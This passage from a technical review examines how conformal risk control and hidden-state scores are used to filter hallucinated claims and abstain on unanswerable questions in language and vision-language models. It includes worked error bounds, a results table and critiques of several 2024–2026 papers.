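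Raising the threshold can increase this loss, because deleting a true claim from that description would leave one false claim out of four. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) distinguishes standard conformal risk control, which needs a loss that moves in only one direction, from a method called learn-then-test, which handles more general losses. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore use learn-then-test. They average the losses over the *n* calibration images to get $\hat R(\lambda)$, then add a margin to get an upper confidence bound:

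$$\text{UCB}(\lambda)=\hat R(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *δ* is the accepted chance that the true average loss is above the bound. With *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 400, the margin is 0.054, so a threshold meets a 10% target only if its observed loss is at most 4.6%. The method uses the lowest threshold that meets the target, because that one deletes the fewest claims.

In one example, the method deleted claims with a verification probability below 0.940. It deleted the false claim that each baseball player in a photograph was holding a bat, which scored 0.619. It also deleted a true claim about a wine glass in another photograph, which scored 0.927.

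### Why 10% becomes 17%

The bound above holds for a single threshold chosen in advance. Testing many thresholds gives more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. Every distinct claim score is a candidate, and with up to 50 claims per image there could be 20,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total chance of a mistake at 10% by allowing each threshold a chance of only 0.1/20,000. This raises the margin to

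$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(20{,}000/0.1)}{2\times400}}\approx0.124$$

Atabuzzaman and colleagues still select the threshold with the smaller margin of 0.054, so they have to add the difference between the two margins to the guaranteed error level, which becomes 0.10 + 0.124 − 0.054 = 0.170. A user who requests a 10% error level is therefore guaranteed a level of at most 17%, with a probability of at least 90%.

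The same formula could not have guaranteed 10% with 400 images. The corrected margin alone is 12.4%, so even a threshold with no observed errors would fail. Such a threshold would need about 630 images to pass. Testing only 20 thresholds fixed in advance would have lowered the guarantee from 17% to 12.8%. The correction is also conservative, because neighbouring thresholds delete nearly the same claims. On new images, the average loss never exceeded 7.5% with either score.

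### Meeting the target by withholding

An empty description has a loss of zero, so filtering with a score as weak as the hidden-state one can meet the target by deleting nearly everything. The table shows how often filtering with each score left an empty description of a photograph from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It also shows the average share of false claims in the non-empty descriptions, calculated as the published loss divided by the share of descriptions that were not empty.

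| Model | Hidden-state score: emptied | False claims in the rest | Verification: emptied | False claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64% | 8% | 25% | 7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 12% | 23% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 73% | 25% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 61% | 19% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 12% | 0% | 4% |

Filtering with the hidden-state score left far more descriptions empty, and the remaining descriptions usually had a larger share of false claims. With Llama-3.2-Vision, a quarter of the claims a reader would see were false, although the published loss was 6.7%.

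On detailed captions and invoices, filtering with the hidden-state score left 87% to 94% of descriptions empty. In the worst case, LLaVA-1.5's captions, the published loss was 5.2%, but on average more than half of the claims in the remaining descriptions were false. That share is uncertain because only about ten descriptions remained. Such a high share doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers the average over all descriptions, including the empty ones.

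Filtering by the verification probability also removed many true claims. On MSCOCO, 59% to 88% of the deleted claims were true, depending on the model. The share of descriptions left empty understates the loss of useful content, because a description can lose most of that content and still keep one claim.

Labelling mistakes can cause filtering to empty more descriptions. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions left empty after filtering by verification probability rose from 25% to 54%. Most claims were true, so the flips made the descriptions look less accurate and raised the threshold. Labels that are consistently too lenient could lower the threshold and let too many false claims through.

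### Guaranteeing the answers that remain

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users need to know how often the answers they see are correct. They choose a threshold that answers a set share of questions, then use Bayes' rule to calculate a lower bound on accuracy, which is roughly

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{shown})\ge\frac{P(\text{shown}\mid\text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{shown})}$$

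If half of a model's answers are correct, and a threshold lets through 60% of all answers and 80% of the correct ones, about 67% of the answers shown are correct. The bound is less strict than it looks because it uses the share of correct answers in the calibration set as the true share, with no margin for sampling error.

Their score uses how much each feed-forward update contributes, the angle through which the hidden state turns, and its alignment with the average direction for questions the model answered correctly. They expect larger turns to accompany right answers, contrary to the assumption in Chain-of-Embedding. The product of contribution and angle was higher for right answers, but this does not show that the angles themselves were larger.

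A trained classifier combines these signals with token probabilities. With Gemma-3-4B, the method's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.56 to 0.80 for the best of eight existing methods on each. The method needed labels for most of the data, because 80% of each dataset was used for reference and training examples before calibration.

### Future cases must resemble the calibration set

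All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, both have to come from the same kind of source, so a threshold calibrated on everyday photographs has no guarantee on invoices. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and the error rate on a rare subject can be much higher.

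Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, try to reduce the damage from a change of subject by calibrating on a different internal quantity, layer-wise usable information. It measures how much the question helps each layer predict the answer. They run the answer through the model twice, once with the question and once without it, and read each layer's predictions with the logit lens. For an answer *y* with *T* tokens and a question *x*, the information at layer *ℓ* is

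$$I_\ell=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{p^{(\ell)}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{p^{(\ell)}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

For each layer, the score takes the natural log of the ratio of the answer's probability with the question to its probability without it, then adds these values over all layers. Suppose three layers give the one-token answer "Canberra" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 with the question, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 without it. The layers contribute 0, 1.39 and 4.09, for a total of 5.48.

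A similarity score compares hidden states within a single run, whereas usable information compares predictions from two runs at the same depth. A hidden state that barely changes after layer 10 has high between-layer similarity whether or not it favours "Canberra", but its usable information is high only if it does. High usable information doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. The question about Australia's capital could also make "Sydney" much more likely, so errors that rest on a false association should score well too.

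### From unanswerable questions to answer sets

Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, introduced the measure to find questions that a supplied passage cannot answer. They measured how much the passage helped the model predict the question's tokens. In a children's story about a fish called Asta, "What was the name of the fish?" scored −6.8, while "Were they excited?", which the story doesn't answer, scored −7.7. Both scores are negative, meaning the passage made the questions harder to predict, so only the difference between the scores is useful here.

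The result depended on the instruction that came with the question. On 100 questions from QuAC, a set of conversations about a text, the average score was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones when the instruction was about whether the question was answerable. With the irrelevant instruction "Do you like your answer?", the averages were 0.161 and −0.023. A threshold chosen with one instruction could therefore fail with another.

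Wang, Kuang and colleagues apply the measure to sampled answers instead. They draw 10 to 50 answers to each question, rescale the information values for that question to run from 0 to 1, and average them over the samples that give the same answer. An answer's final score is the mean of this average and its share of the samples. If 12 of 20 samples are "Canberra" and their rescaled values average 0.8, the answer scores (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

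The method then returns every sampled answer that scores above a threshold, instead of showing or withholding a single answer. It finds the score of the highest-scoring correct answer to each calibration question. If the target error is 10%, it uses these scores to set the threshold low enough that the returned list includes a correct answer for at least 90% of future questions. When the score is poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, the method has to return longer lists to meet this target. If the samples contain no correct answer for 15% of questions, no threshold can bring the error rate much below 15%.

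The main test used one subject in MMLU-Pro for calibration and another for testing. Across five models, the share of lists without a correct answer fell from 14.4% with an existing method to 11.9% with the new one, and the average list shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The paper does not give the target for these figures, but if it was 10%, both methods missed it. The experiment also does not test information and answer frequency separately, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the hidden layers.

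### Withholding before the model answers

A program could save more computation by scoring the question and stopping before the model writes anything. For mathematics questions that ask for something undefined, Du's measure of distance from the average answerable prompt was a better signal than searching the finished answer for refusal phrases, which had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.73. Disagreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of at most 0.62, partly because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

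In 20 of the mathematics pairs, the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions was largest at layer 2 in Llama, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen. By the last layer, it had roughly halved. The unanswerable questions stayed far from the answerable average at every layer, but the answerable ones also moved away from it in deeper layers. Du suggests that later layers adapt the representations of answerable questions for writing a reply. Vocabulary is a simpler explanation for the early peak, because early hidden states still depend heavily on the words, and the unanswerable questions often contain unusual phrases such as "the last Fibonacci number". Du acknowledges that unusual wording could account for some of the signal.

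According to Du, the score fails on factual questions because a question with no answer, such as "the capital of France in 2050", has the same form as an ordinary one, so its hidden states stay in the usual region.

The Python pairs contrasted expressions such as `max([3, 1, 4])` with ones such as `max([])`, which raises an error. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.82, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen. The method inflates the AUROC because the answerable prompts being tested also define the average, which pulls it towards them. Thirty answerable and thirty unanswerable prompts with unrelated vectors and no real difference would still produce a gap of about 0.26 after centring, compared with the 0.29 to 0.41 that Du measured. Matching the prompts in pairs should reduce this bias, and Du's significance test allows for it, but the AUROC does not. Computing the average from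 a separate set of answerable prompts would remove the bias.

A large distance also did not determine how a model would respond. "The next prime after the largest prime" was far from the average in both Llama and Qwen, but Qwen correctly declined to answer while Llama made something up. Blocking every distant question would therefore also block some good replies.

### Cost, access and recalibration

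Scoring only the question takes the least computation. If the signal in layers 2 to 5 proves reliable, a program could stop running the model after layer 5. The method from Kim, Lamb and colleagues adds a short second run without the passage, which brings the total computation to 1.01 to 1.16 times that of one run. The two scores for image descriptions each need an extra run for every claim. Wang, Kuang and colleagues draw 10 to 50 answers, which loses most of the advantage over older sampling methods.

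The verification probability needs only the output scores for "Yes" and "No", not the activations, so it also works with a proprietary model if the service returns those scores. In the image experiments it filtered answers better than the hidden-state score, so there is little reason to use the hidden-state score there.

A calibrated threshold applies only to the model that produced the calibration data. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that further training or a new version requires recalibration, including when a company updates a model behind its service. Recalibration requires new labels from people or a checked judge as well as new scores, because the updated model may write different answers.
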